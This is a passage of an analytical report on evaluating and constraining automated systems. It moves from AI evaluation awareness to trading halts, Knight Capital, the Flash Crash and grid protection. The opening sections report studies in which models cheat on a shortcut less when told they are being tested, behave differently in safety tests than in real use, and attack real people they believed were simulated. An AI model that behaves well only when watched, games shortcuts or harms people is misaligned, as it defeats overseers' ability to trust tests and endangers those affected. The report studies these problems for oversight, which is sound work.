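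Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is lower because it counts only transcripts in which the model's internal activity connected awareness of a test with a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports this figure as 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit of behaviour, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it. The 96 per cent includes every run in which the model raised the possibility that it was being tested, whatever it concluded and whether or not this changed anything.

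Written reasoning may also understate awareness. Anthropic reported in June that an earlier model, Mythos 5, did not always put its awareness into words. Models can also do more without writing anything down. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best model AISI had tested. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that some of the properties they track are weakening faster than they expected.

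Awareness is easier to measure than its effect on behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, a publicly available model, in an environment with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference, with rates of 57 and 53 per cent. The experiment used one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

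Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite pattern. All six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling the models they were being tested made no significant difference. Describing the test's purpose changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. The gaps were largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose.

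The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The sentence that peralice added mentioned the behaviour of agents, which also hinted at what the test was for. Newer models may also react more strongly. Together, the results suggest that a test can make a model look safer or less safe than it is in use, depending on what the model believes the test is about. Hsu and Arnesen could measure the difference only because they had data from real use.

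Good test results are less informative when a model recognises the test, even though recognising it is not misconduct. A well-behaved model might notice that a situation is artificial, mention it and then act exactly as it would otherwise. But in the worst case, runs where the model suspects a test provide no evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. If that applied to 96 per cent of 10,000 clean sessions, only 400 would count. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.75 per cent on the failure rate, or 7,500 failures a day instead of 300. The real loss of information is probably smaller, because considering the possibility of a test often doesn't change a model's behaviour.

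The same reasoning shows why awareness doesn't increase suspicion. Imagine a model that misbehaves only when it does not recognise a test. Let $r$ be the share of tests it recognises and $f$ the chance that it misbehaves in one it does not recognise. It passes $n$ tests with probability

$$\left(1-(1-r)f\right)^n.$$

With $f$ at 10 per cent, the chance that all 50 tests are clean is about 0.5 per cent if the model recognises none of them and about 82 per cent if it recognises 96 per cent. If an evaluator starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that the model is of this kind, and the alternative is a model that always behaves well, 50 clean tests would reduce the suspicion to about 0.06 per cent in the first case but only to about 8.3 per cent in the second. The suspicion doesn't rise above 10 per cent because a well-behaved model of the same ability would recognise the tests just as often.

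Bad test results keep more of their value than good ones. In AISI's incident, Claude Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it targeted were simulated, although they were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the reasons it gave for this belief were invalid, and that it often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

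The model's tendencies exist before deployment, so better tests or better ways of reading its internal activity might reveal them. This failure is therefore not strictly limited to runtime, although with present methods it may only become observable in operation. An enforced limit does not depend on detecting these tendencies. If the payment program is blocked from changing bank details, it cannot change them even if it behaves differently in operation than in tests.

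### What a constraint can do for each failure

| Failure | Could an ex ante constraint prevent it? | Could it limit the damage without detecting the failure? | Only at runtime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too rare for the test sample | Yes, if the system never needs the harmful action | Yes, for example through the balance in the account | No, the fault already exists |
| Deployed version or setting differs from the tested one | Yes, by a comparison before the system starts | Yes | No |
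| Changed conditions | Partly, by sending untested kinds of case to a person | Yes | The change is, the weakness usually is not |
| Interaction between acceptable systems | Only if somebody can examine both systems | Yes, for example through a price ceiling | Yes, if the other system is secret or new |
| Wrong specification | Not if the constraint contains the same mistake | Only if the limit is independent of the mistake and low enough to matter | No |
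| Instruction that depends on the live situation | Only by forbidding the action altogether | Yes, by keeping the action reversible | Yes |
| Adversary who adapts | Yes, if it removes something the attacker needs | Yes | Yes, for methods that did not exist before |
| Different behaviour in tests | Yes, for actions it blocks | Yes | No, but tests may not reveal it |

When a failure is strictly runtime-only, the missing fact usually comes from outside the system, such as a rival's new rule, a colleague's rescue of 40 orders, or a fraudster's idea. More testing of the system alone will not reveal such facts. A limit can often still reduce the damage, but only when the harm depends on something it restricts, such as money or the number of deleted records. For example, a cap on the number of emails an agent sends does little if the first one contains the company's trade secrets.

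### Failures that monitors also miss

A monitor that reacts to events can't prevent harm that is complete as soon as the first event occurs. If an agent emails a confidential customer list to a stranger and a monitor reads the record of sent mail a tenth of a second later, the monitor can stop a second email, but any delay is too long to stop the first. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem with open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. Developers can't recall these models after release, and people can use them where nobody is monitoring.

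Checking an AI system's output before it is sent can help, but only if the danger can be recognised from what is known at that moment. If the system gives a patient advice that is dangerous because of an undiscovered interaction between two medicines, the advice will look correct to every monitor, and the first evidence of the problem will be an injury. Releasing the system gradually limits the harm. If only 1 per cent of users have access in the first week, far fewer people can receive the same advice before doctors report the problem.

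Other harms develop too slowly, or affect each person too little, for a monitor to notice them in individual events. Suppose a program that selects job applicants invites 20 per cent of one group to an interview and 19 per cent of an equally qualified second group. Any single rejection looks normal. An investigator would need about 25,000 applicants from each group to distinguish the difference from chance by the usual statistical standards. A company that receives 500 applicants a year from each group would need 50 years to collect that many. A hundred such companies using the same program could do so in six months if they shared their data, but Rao and colleagues found that arrangements for sharing information about deployed AI are immature.

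Other failures take a long time to appear. If a lender's program approves 1,000 loans a day and a bad loan takes a year to go wrong, the program will approve another 365,000 before the lender knows how the first day's loans turned out. A faster monitor would not help, because the outcome depends on what the borrowers do during that year. The lender could look for early signs such as late payments, or approve fewer loans until the first results arrive. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the workshops' findings, lists how often to monitor among the open questions.

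People affected by a system can report some of what its monitors miss. Stanford HAI proposes a public system for reporting failures and harms involving AI, like those in other fields. It argues that policymakers recognised the harms of social media late because nobody required the platforms to monitor or report them systematically. Reporting would work well for cases such as the dangerous medical advice, where a doctor can see the injury and connect it with the advice. It would work less well for the job applicants, because someone who doesn't get an interview can't know that her group's chances were one percentage point lower.

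## Trading halts and pre-trade limits

US share trading is a useful test of the three positions because brokers and exchanges use fixed limits, automatic halts and human judgement together, and regulators have investigated in detail the days when these went wrong. Speed is one difficulty. In *The Five-Second Pause*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie puts the fastest human reaction to a simple stimulus, such as a sudden sound, at about 140 milliseconds. A London trading platform of the time could process an order in 124 microseconds, so it could process more than a thousand orders, one after another, before a person reacted to the first.

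### From single orders to the whole market

Brokers make the earliest check, before an order reaches an exchange. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to a market. As the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains, these brokers must have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, that look like duplicates, or whose price or size is out of bounds. The broker has to review these controls regularly, and its chief executive has to certify them every year. An order waits for the check, as an action by Claude Code waits for the classifier, so the broker can stop a bad order before it does any harm.

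The exchanges then apply price bands to each share. The band for most large companies' shares is 5 per cent either side of the average price over the previous five minutes, according to the *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) from the exchanges' limit up-limit down (LULD) Plan Operating Committee. If the average is $25, nobody can trade below $23.75 or above $26.25. Before a pause, the exchanges allow 15 seconds' grace, which they call a limit state. There were 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses in 2025, so about nine in ten limit states ended without a pause.

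Because the band follows the average, it reacts to how fast a price moves, not how far. A share that loses half a per cent every minute stays close to its five-minute average and can lose a quarter of its value in an hour without triggering a trading pause. Market-wide halts instead compare the S&P 500 with the previous day's close, so a slow slide counts as much as a sudden drop.

| Control | Trigger | Response |
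|---|---|---|
| Broker's order check | Order exceeds the broker's own price, size or capital limits | Broker's software blocks the order |
| Daytime price band, shares above $3 | Price 5% from the five-minute average for large companies, 10% for most others | No trades outside the band, and a five-minute pause if the price is stuck at its edge for 15 seconds |
| Daytime price band, shares from $0.75 to $3 | Price 20% from the five-minute average | The same |
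| Market-wide halt | S&P 500 down 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. | All trading stops for at least 15 minutes |
| Market-wide closure | S&P 500 down 20% | All trading stops for the day |
| Overnight price band | Price 20% beyond the evening's reference prices | No trades outside the band and no automatic pause |

The bands for large companies double in width during the last 25 minutes of the day. According to the NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), the 7 and 13 per cent halts can each occur only once a day. If the market reopens after the 7 per cent halt and returns to that level, trading continues unless the fall reaches 13 per cent.

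The exchanges made no substantive changes to the price bands in 2025, but the overnight band is new. US exchanges were due to begin overnight trading, from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., on Sunday 6 December 2026, and the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets out the protections for those hours. The band depends on two prices, the official close and the last trade as of 7:45 p.m. If a share closes at $50 and that last trade is at $52, the lower limit is 20 per cent below $50, or $40, and the upper limit is 20 per cent above $52, or $62.40. These limits stay fixed all night.

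There is no automatic pause, but the exchange that lists a share may halt it, for example if traders keep placing orders outside the band. A share halted overnight stays halted until the session ends, when more people are trading. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reports that overnight trades through brokers and private venues made up only 0.8 per cent of volume in the second quarter of 2026. With so few buyers at night, a five-minute pause might not attract many more, which is a good reason to leave the decision to someone who can keep the share closed until morning.

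### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10 per cent of trading in US-listed shares. Its router, SMARS, split customers' orders, known as parent orders, into smaller child orders to send to exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter that added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders when the parent was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

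In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's servers for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that would start on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, early orders caused an internal system at Knight to start sending a group of staff emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not look at them when they arrived.

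After the open, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders because it received no signal that the parent orders were complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded their completion but did not pass that information to the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It eventually lost more than $460 million. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

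At the open, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to a customer's order. But the tool they were watching, PMON, displayed positions only after the trades had taken place and could not stop an order. It sent no alerts, so staff had to spot problems themselves. It also did not display the limits, so they had to know them already, and its figures were late and inaccurate in heavy trading. The account had a limit of $2 million. If the $6.65 billion of unwanted positions built up evenly, Knight was adding about $2.5 million a second and passed the limit within the first second.

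Knight had no procedure for such an incident. The technology team searched for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market and kept sending orders. They then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This was a plausible guess, since the new code was the obvious change, but without it the flag switched on Power Peg on those servers too, and the number of orders grew.

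Nobody could have prevented the losses in the first second, but 45 minutes was long enough to disconnect the router. If losses were proportional to the time connected, disconnecting it after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million. To do that, staff needed only to see that the position was absurd, but they attempted the much harder task of diagnosing the fault in Power Peg. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance about when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

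### Which missing control would have been enough

Several controls could have prevented the accident before trading began. The SEC mentions having a second technician check the installation and testing Power Peg after the 2005 change. It also suggests that Knight could have monitored the emails. The first email arrived 89 minutes before the market opened, and someone who read one might well have asked why a function Knight had abandoned nine years earlier was producing errors. This supports the case for human supervision, provided the evidence reaches someone with time to consider it.

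These measures would all have had to catch this particular mistake. A check on the router's output would not. Let $Q$ be the number of shares in a parent order, $F$ the number already traded for it and $O$ the number in child orders still waiting at exchanges. A new child order for $c$ shares may leave only if

$$F + O + c \le Q.$$

If a customer wants 500 shares, and 300 have been bought and 100 are on order, the check would allow orders for another 100 and block any beyond that. It would have blocked the first surplus order on 1 August, whether the cause was old code, a typing error or sabotage. The limit it enforces is a safety property in Schneider's sense, and checking it requires only running totals. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.

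Power Peg's counter originally did part of this job. It stopped because somebody rearranged the code around it, and nobody noticed for seven years because nobody was using the function. A limit therefore protects better when it runs in a separate program from the one it restrains, and it needs testing after every change, much as Dearden wants for valves and sensors.

A limit on the whole firm's exposure would have been cruder but also effective. At the average pace, Knight would have reached a threshold of $100 million in about 40 seconds, and if losses were again proportional, it would have lost about $7 million. This limit does not require matching each trade to a customer's order, so it could also catch faults elsewhere in the firm. But it lets errors through until they add up to the threshold, and then blocks good orders along with bad ones.

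Knight had controls that automatically shut down some strategies in one trading group when they lost too much. It also limited each order's price to within 9.5 per cent of the market price, but a price limit cannot stop millions of orders at ordinary prices. The limit also did not cover the 212 orders, because they had arrived before the market opened, for the opening auction.

Rule 15c3-5 had been in force for about a year when the accident happened, so regulators had not overlooked the risk. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The review largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk kept using test data from a weekend exercise, and the changes it made in response addressed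 only that problem. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but the SEC pointed out that this did not certify that the controls themselves complied.

The Knight case is strong evidence for setting limits in advance, as long as software enforces them on live orders. Knight's managers did approve the system, so the case offers little support for relying on advance approval.

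### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, although no program had malfunctioned in the way Knight's router later did. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of the investigation by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures. Investors were already nervous about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. a large fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 index), worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the same company had taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts in an earlier sale conducted partly by hand.

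High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon tried to resell them, largely to one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the fund company's program sold faster. Between 2:41 and 2:45:27 the price fell by more than 5 per cent, and the value of orders waiting to buy dropped to less than 1 per cent of the morning's level.

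At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains the mechanism. Many investors leave "stop" orders, which sell automatically if the price falls to a certain level. One such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. The software checks whether a chain of these orders would move the price beyond a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 index points, or about 0.6 per cent at the time. If so, it stops executing trades but still lets people enter, change and cancel orders. It then holds an auction, as it does at the start of each day, to set a price for restarting.

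When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices stabilised and soon began to rise. The market-wide breakers never triggered that day. The fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51 and sold more than half of its 75,000 contracts after the low point, while prices were rising. So the pause cannot have worked by removing the source of the selling.

The five-second pause gave buyers time. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders who act as go-betweens, including the high-frequency ones, never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, compared with the 75,000 for sale. They were fast enough to buy but would not take on that much risk. The investors who could take it on were too slow to keep up with prices. During the pause, their orders could accumulate without anyone trading against them, and the auction then matched buyers and sellers at a single price. A faster monitor could not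 have replaced the pause, because the market needed the delay itself. Providing that delay is also the third of the supervisor's functions, and here a timer performed it.

Investigators reported that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause. The timing is striking, but one recovery does not prove that the pause caused it. Prices had already fallen a long way, and bargain hunters might have arrived anyway. Regulators' staff took almost five months to publish their full findings (the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates them to 30 September), but the exchange's software could interrupt the fall without identifying its cause.

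### When firms stop separately

While futures were recovering, the market for individual shares got worse. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far. Others had staff watching screens with what MacKenzie describes as a large red stop button. Some feared that their price data were wrong, or that there had been a catastrophe they had not heard about. After the pause, each firm had to decide whether to return. Some came back with worse prices or traded by hand in a few shares, and a significant number withdrew completely.

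Each of these decisions was reasonable for the firm that made it, because a firm that is not trading cannot lose money on new trades. But investors' orders to sell kept arriving. If ten firms each offer to buy 1,000 shares at about $40, an investor can easily sell 2,000 at that price. If nine of them pause, the first 1,000 shares still sell for about $40, but the rest go to the next-best offer. On 6 May that was often a "stub quote", a price such as one cent that nobody expects to trade at, which firms posted only because they had a duty to quote something. Shares in the consultancy Accenture fell from about $40.50 to a cent, while shares in the auction house Sotheby's rose from about $33 to $99,999.99.

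Stopping was thus safe for each firm but not for the market, much as disconnecting equipment to protect it can spread a disturbance through a power grid. The exchange's five-second pause avoided this problem by stopping buyers and sellers at the same moment and restarting them together. The investigators drew a similar distinction, and the SEC soon approved trials of a pause that halted trading in a share on every US exchange at once. Today's price bands developed from those trials.

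Even a coordinated pause in one share can disrupt trading in others. On 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, the price bands caused 1,278 pauses in 471 US shares and exchange-traded funds, by the SEC staff's count. The average in 2025 was 43 a day. Most of the pauses that day in 2015 were in the funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders usually keep a fund's price near the value of its basket by buying one and selling the other. When some of the shares in the basket are paused or have not opened, these traders can't tell what the fund is worth or protect themselves against a loss, so they withdraw. The fund's price then drops to the limit of its own band, and the fund is paused too. The pauses that morning probably prolonged some of the disorder they were meant to contain. The exchanges later changed how shares reopen.

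### Thresholds that attract prices

A halt can also affect the market before it happens, because traders know the threshold. Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) showed in theory that traders who expect a halt bring their trades forward, which can make prices swing more. If one market is about to halt, some traders also move to another.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model of a whole market with and without a circuit breaker. Vereckey explains the mechanism, with Hui Chen's help, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. Investors can't sell during a halt, whatever news arrives, so they want to hold fewer shares when a halt looks likely. The price must then fall to attract other people to hold the rest. The lower price is closer to the threshold for a halt, which makes a halt more likely and makes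 more investors want to sell. Traders call this the "magnet effect".

A simpler calculation gives an idea of how strong this could be. If the index moves up and down at random with no trend, the chance that it falls by at least $d$ at some point before the close is

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{s}\right),$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of its movement over the rest of the day and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. With the index 2 percentage points above the threshold and $s$ at 1 point, the chance of a halt is about 5 per cent. If nervousness about the halt raises $s$ to 1.5 points, the chance becomes about 18 per cent.

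Chen and colleagues also examined trading in E-mini contracts from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a threshold, prices became more volatile, further sharp falls became more likely, and trading increased. The rise in volatility accelerated close to the threshold. Their model predicts this pattern, but large falls are usually turbulent with or without a breaker, so the pattern alone is not enough to tell how much of the turbulence the threshold caused. In the model, a breaker can leave investors better or worse off, so the model is not an argument for abolishing halts.

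China's experience in January 2016 looks like a severe case of the magnet effect. The authorities introduced a breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The market reached the first threshold on two of the first four trading days, and both times fell to the second within minutes of reopening. Anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had reason to hurry, because a slightly larger fall would close the market. The authorities suspended the breaker after the fourth day. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues studied price discovery, volatility and traders' behaviour on those two days and found that the breaker had failed.

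Chen blames the narrow threshold. Chinese shares are more volatile than American ones, so a fall of 5 per cent is less unusual there. If a market's daily movements have a standard deviation of 1 per cent, a 5 per cent fall is five standard deviations and almost never happens by chance. If the standard deviation is 2.5 per cent, the same fall is only two. For the same reason, a threshold chosen in a calm year can be too tight in a crisis.

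One remedy is to use a different trigger. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds, also in a model, that a halt triggered by a set level of volatility attracts prices less than one triggered by a set price. Chen wants regulators to look for direct evidence that a market has stopped working, such as disorderly trading. The disappearance of buyers on 6 May 2010 would have been such evidence. These triggers would be harder for traders to anticipate, but also harder to understand.

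### The halts of March 2020

Between 1988 and the start of 2020, the US market-wide circuit breaker halted trading only once, in October 1997. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, it halted trading four times in ten days. Chen found no obvious signs of dysfunction as the market approached the threshold each time, and he thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts. Investors had learned of a real threat to the economy, and falling prices were a sensible response.

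A working group of exchanges and other firms that reviewed the four halts for the SEC was more favourable. It concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, and it recommended keeping the thresholds. The group included exchanges that run the circuit breakers, so it was partly judging its own members' rules, but it had detailed data on what happened before and after each halt.

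Neither side can say what the market would have done on the same days without a halt. March 2020 is also a poor test of the magnet effect, because three of the four halts came within six minutes of the open. Most of the fall on those mornings had happened overnight, so traders had little time during regular trading to sell in anticipation of a halt. The clearest lesson is that a 7 per cent threshold and a 15-minute halt did not set off the kind of collapse that China had seen, and the market did not go on to reach 13 per cent on any of the four days.

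*Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares a falling market to a bank run, since people sell because they expect others to sell. Trading halts are the standard tool against such runs, but the paper describes them as poorly understood. If a fall is mainly a run, a halt gives people time to find out that nothing fundamental has changed. In March 2020 the fundamentals had changed, and the halts delayed investors who needed to sell for good reasons.

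### What people still decide

After a market-wide halt, the exchange has to find a price for each share again. On the New York Stock Exchange, designated market makers, the firms responsible for orderly trading in particular shares, do this through an auction. They can let software run it or run it by hand if conditions call for it, and a manual auction may start later than the 15-minute minimum. Its sister exchange, NYSE Arca, leaves the task to software. If the program can't match the orders at a price within a preset range, it widens the range and tries again after five minutes. Reopening therefore doesn't strictly require a person, but the New York exchange keeps the option of a manual auction because a market maker can delay it for reasons that the range doesn't capture.

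People also decide whether to cancel trades. After the close on 6 May 2010, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices 60 per cent or more away from those at 2:40 p.m. This undid the worst results, such as the sales at one cent, but a sale 59 per cent below the earlier price stood.

The power to cancel trades did harm during the crash. A trader who bought a $40 share for $15 and sold it ten minutes later for $30 seemed to have made $15. But the exchanges would cancel the purchase, because it was more than 60 per cent below the earlier price, and let the sale stand. He would then have sold a share he did not own and would have to buy one at $40, losing $10. Firms gave fear of this as one reason for withdrawing, which left fewer buyers as prices fell. In September 2010 the SEC approved more objective criteria for cancelling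 trades, so that traders could predict the decision. The price bands now prevent many trades that would once have been cancelled.

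## Automatic protection in power grids

A fault on a high-voltage line can draw many times the normal current and must be interrupted within a fraction of a second. If it burns out a transformer, nobody can reverse the damage the way an exchange can cancel a trade at an absurd price after the market closes. Grid engineers gave the job of interrupting faults to protective relays generations ago. People choose the relay settings beforehand, operate the grid and restore supply after a failure, but they take no part in the fastest decisions. If automatic monitors can replace slow supervisors anywhere, they should be able to do so in power grids.

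### How a relay decides

Instrument transformers scale a line's voltage and current down to levels that a relay can safely measure. The simplest relay compares the current with a threshold. On a transmission grid, where a heavy load and a distant fault can draw similar currents, engineers often use distance relays, which divide the voltage by the current:

$$Z = \frac{V}{I}.$$

The result is called the apparent impedance. It drops during a short circuit because the voltage falls while the current surges, and it is lower the closer the fault is, since every kilometre of wire adds impedance. Suppose a line has an impedance of 30 ohms from end to end and normally carries 1,000 amperes at 200,000 volts. The relay measures 200 ohms. A short circuit two-thirds of the way along the line brings the reading down to 20 ohms, and the relay commands the circuit breaker at its end to open. A second relay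 does the same at the far end. (Real relays also use the phase angle between voltage and current, which this example leaves out.)

The same relay can back up neighbouring lines if their own relays or breakers fail. Engineers divide its range into zones, with longer delays for more distant faults to keep the disconnected area small. A reading below 24 ohms means that the fault is on the relay's own line, so it trips at once. Below 40 ohms, the fault may lie just beyond the far end, and the relay waits perhaps a third of a second for a relay closer to the fault to act. Below 90 ohms, it waits a second or more. If the reading recovers in the meantime, the relay does not trip.

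This arrangement is one reason engineers fix the settings in advance. The backup relay can safely wait a third of a second only because its designers know that the nearer relay should have acted by then. If every relay revised its own settings from moment to moment, no relay's settings could be based on how its neighbours would act. Fixed settings also allow engineers to test a relay against simulated faults before they install it. But a setting reflects an engineer's assumptions about what a fault looks like. In this example, any reading below 90 ohms that lasts a second counts as a short circuit, whatever caused it.

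When relays are not enough, slower responses take over. NERC's *Incident Review*, from the body that writes reliability standards for North American grids, describes six faults in Virginia in July 2024 that relays and breakers cleared in 42 to 66 milliseconds each. Automatic load shedding works within seconds. Operators who switch equipment by hand need minutes, and the software that checks whether the grid could survive another failure typically runs every five to fifteen minutes, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). Starting extra power stations takes longer still. On the day of the Iberian blackout, the Spanish grid operator asked for a gas-fired plant that needed an hour and a half to start.

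### Load shedding

When a relay disconnects a power station, the rest of the grid has to make up for the loss. The missing energy comes at first from the spinning rotors of the other generators, which slow down, and the grid's frequency falls with them. If an isolated 50-hertz grid loses generation $\Delta P$ while demand is $P$, the frequency initially changes at a rate of

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{50}{2H}\cdot\frac{\Delta P}{P}$$

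hertz per second. Here $H$ is the energy stored in the rotors divided by demand, which gives a number of seconds. Rouco (2026), in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, calculates 2.31 seconds for the Spanish grid that day. If a grid like that were isolated and lost a tenth of its supply, the frequency would fall by about 1.1 hertz a second. It would drop from 50 to 49 in less than a second, before an operator could read the first alarm.

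Load shedding restores the balance by reducing demand. Relays measure the frequency and disconnect blocks of customers in stages as it falls below successive thresholds. If each stage cuts off 5 per cent of demand, two stages are enough to offset a 10 per cent loss of generation, and nine in ten customers keep their supply. Someone has to choose the blocks and thresholds beforehand and decide which hospitals to spare.

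EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, reports that these schemes have delivered less than expected in major events over the last five years. One reason is local generation. If a district uses 10 megawatts (MW) and its rooftop panels produce 6, cutting it off reduces the load on the grid by only 4 MW. On a sunny spring day the panels might produce 12 MW, and cutting the district off would then deprive the grid of 2 MW that it urgently needs. A relay that measures only frequency can't detect the difference.

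### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, which published its final report, *28 April 2025 Blackout*, in March 2026. The report calls the collapse the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first of its kind, because the cascade involved excessively high voltages.

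Reactive power helps explain how that happened. It is energy that flows back and forth between an alternating-current grid and the equipment connected to it without doing any work. By convention, capacitors produce reactive power and coils absorb it. A surplus raises the voltage. A transmission line produces a nearly constant amount but absorbs an amount proportional to the square of the current (Bialek 2026, *Iberian blackout*). Suppose a line produces 60 units and absorbs 60 at its usual load. If the current halves, it absorbs only 15, which leaves a surplus of 45. Lightly loaded lines therefore push voltages up.

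In the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage swung back and forth across the grid in two episodes. Operators calmed the swings by reconnecting lines and reducing exports, but both measures raised the voltage because they spread less power over more lines. The swings had pulled the voltage down for a time, so operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. By 12:32 the grid looked calm again, with voltages on the main 400-kilovolt (kV) network below 420 kV.

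The timeline below combines Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which describes the final report, with the exact times that Modern Power Systems took from the panel's earlier factual report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW. Smaller wind and solar plants lose another 208 MW, and net demand on local networks rises by about 317 MW. |
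| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on overvoltage and cuts off 355 MW of generation. |
| 12:33:16 | Plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. Load shedding begins. |
| 12:33:20.5 | The link to Morocco trips on low frequency. |
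| 12:33:21.5 | Relays disconnect the alternating-current lines to France. |
| 12:33:24.0 | The direct-current link to France trips, and the Iberian system collapses. |

Only 27 seconds passed between the Granada trip and the final separation. The second round of disconnections came 19 seconds after the first, and the third followed about one second later.

Each disconnection helped to cause the next because Spanish rules made renewable plants absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. Suppose a solar plant that generates 300 MW absorbs 60 units. When it disconnects, the grid loses that absorption. Less power then flows along the lines that served the plant. If one of them is the line in the earlier example and its current halves, the surplus grows by another 45 units. The voltage rises for the plants still connected, and the one with the lowest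 overvoltage setting disconnects next. Rooftop panels disconnected too, since many of them switch themselves off when the voltage is too high.

The Granada relay started this by tripping on high voltage on the transformer's 220-kV side, while the 400-kV side, on the main grid, was at 417.9 kV, within normal limits. Bialek notes that adjustments to a transformer's ratio are deliberately delayed to avoid needless switching, so a fast rise on one side can leave the other side too high for a while. The relay reacted correctly to the voltage it measured, but it received no data on how losing 355 MW would affect Badajoz.

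Even the European scale for classifying grid incidents was designed around slower events. It counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds. Spanish voltages were more than 10 per cent too high for 16 seconds, according to a section of the final report that the blog gruizlegal (2026) reproduces in *Informe final sobre el apagón*.

### Why load shedding could not stop it

According to Power Magazine, the panel confirmed that the defence plans in both countries performed as the rules required. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, separately reported that load shedding on its transmission grid had activated correctly. But engineers had designed the defence plans mainly for a shortage of generation, which makes frequency fall. On 28 April the frequency was falling because excessively high voltage was causing plants to disconnect.

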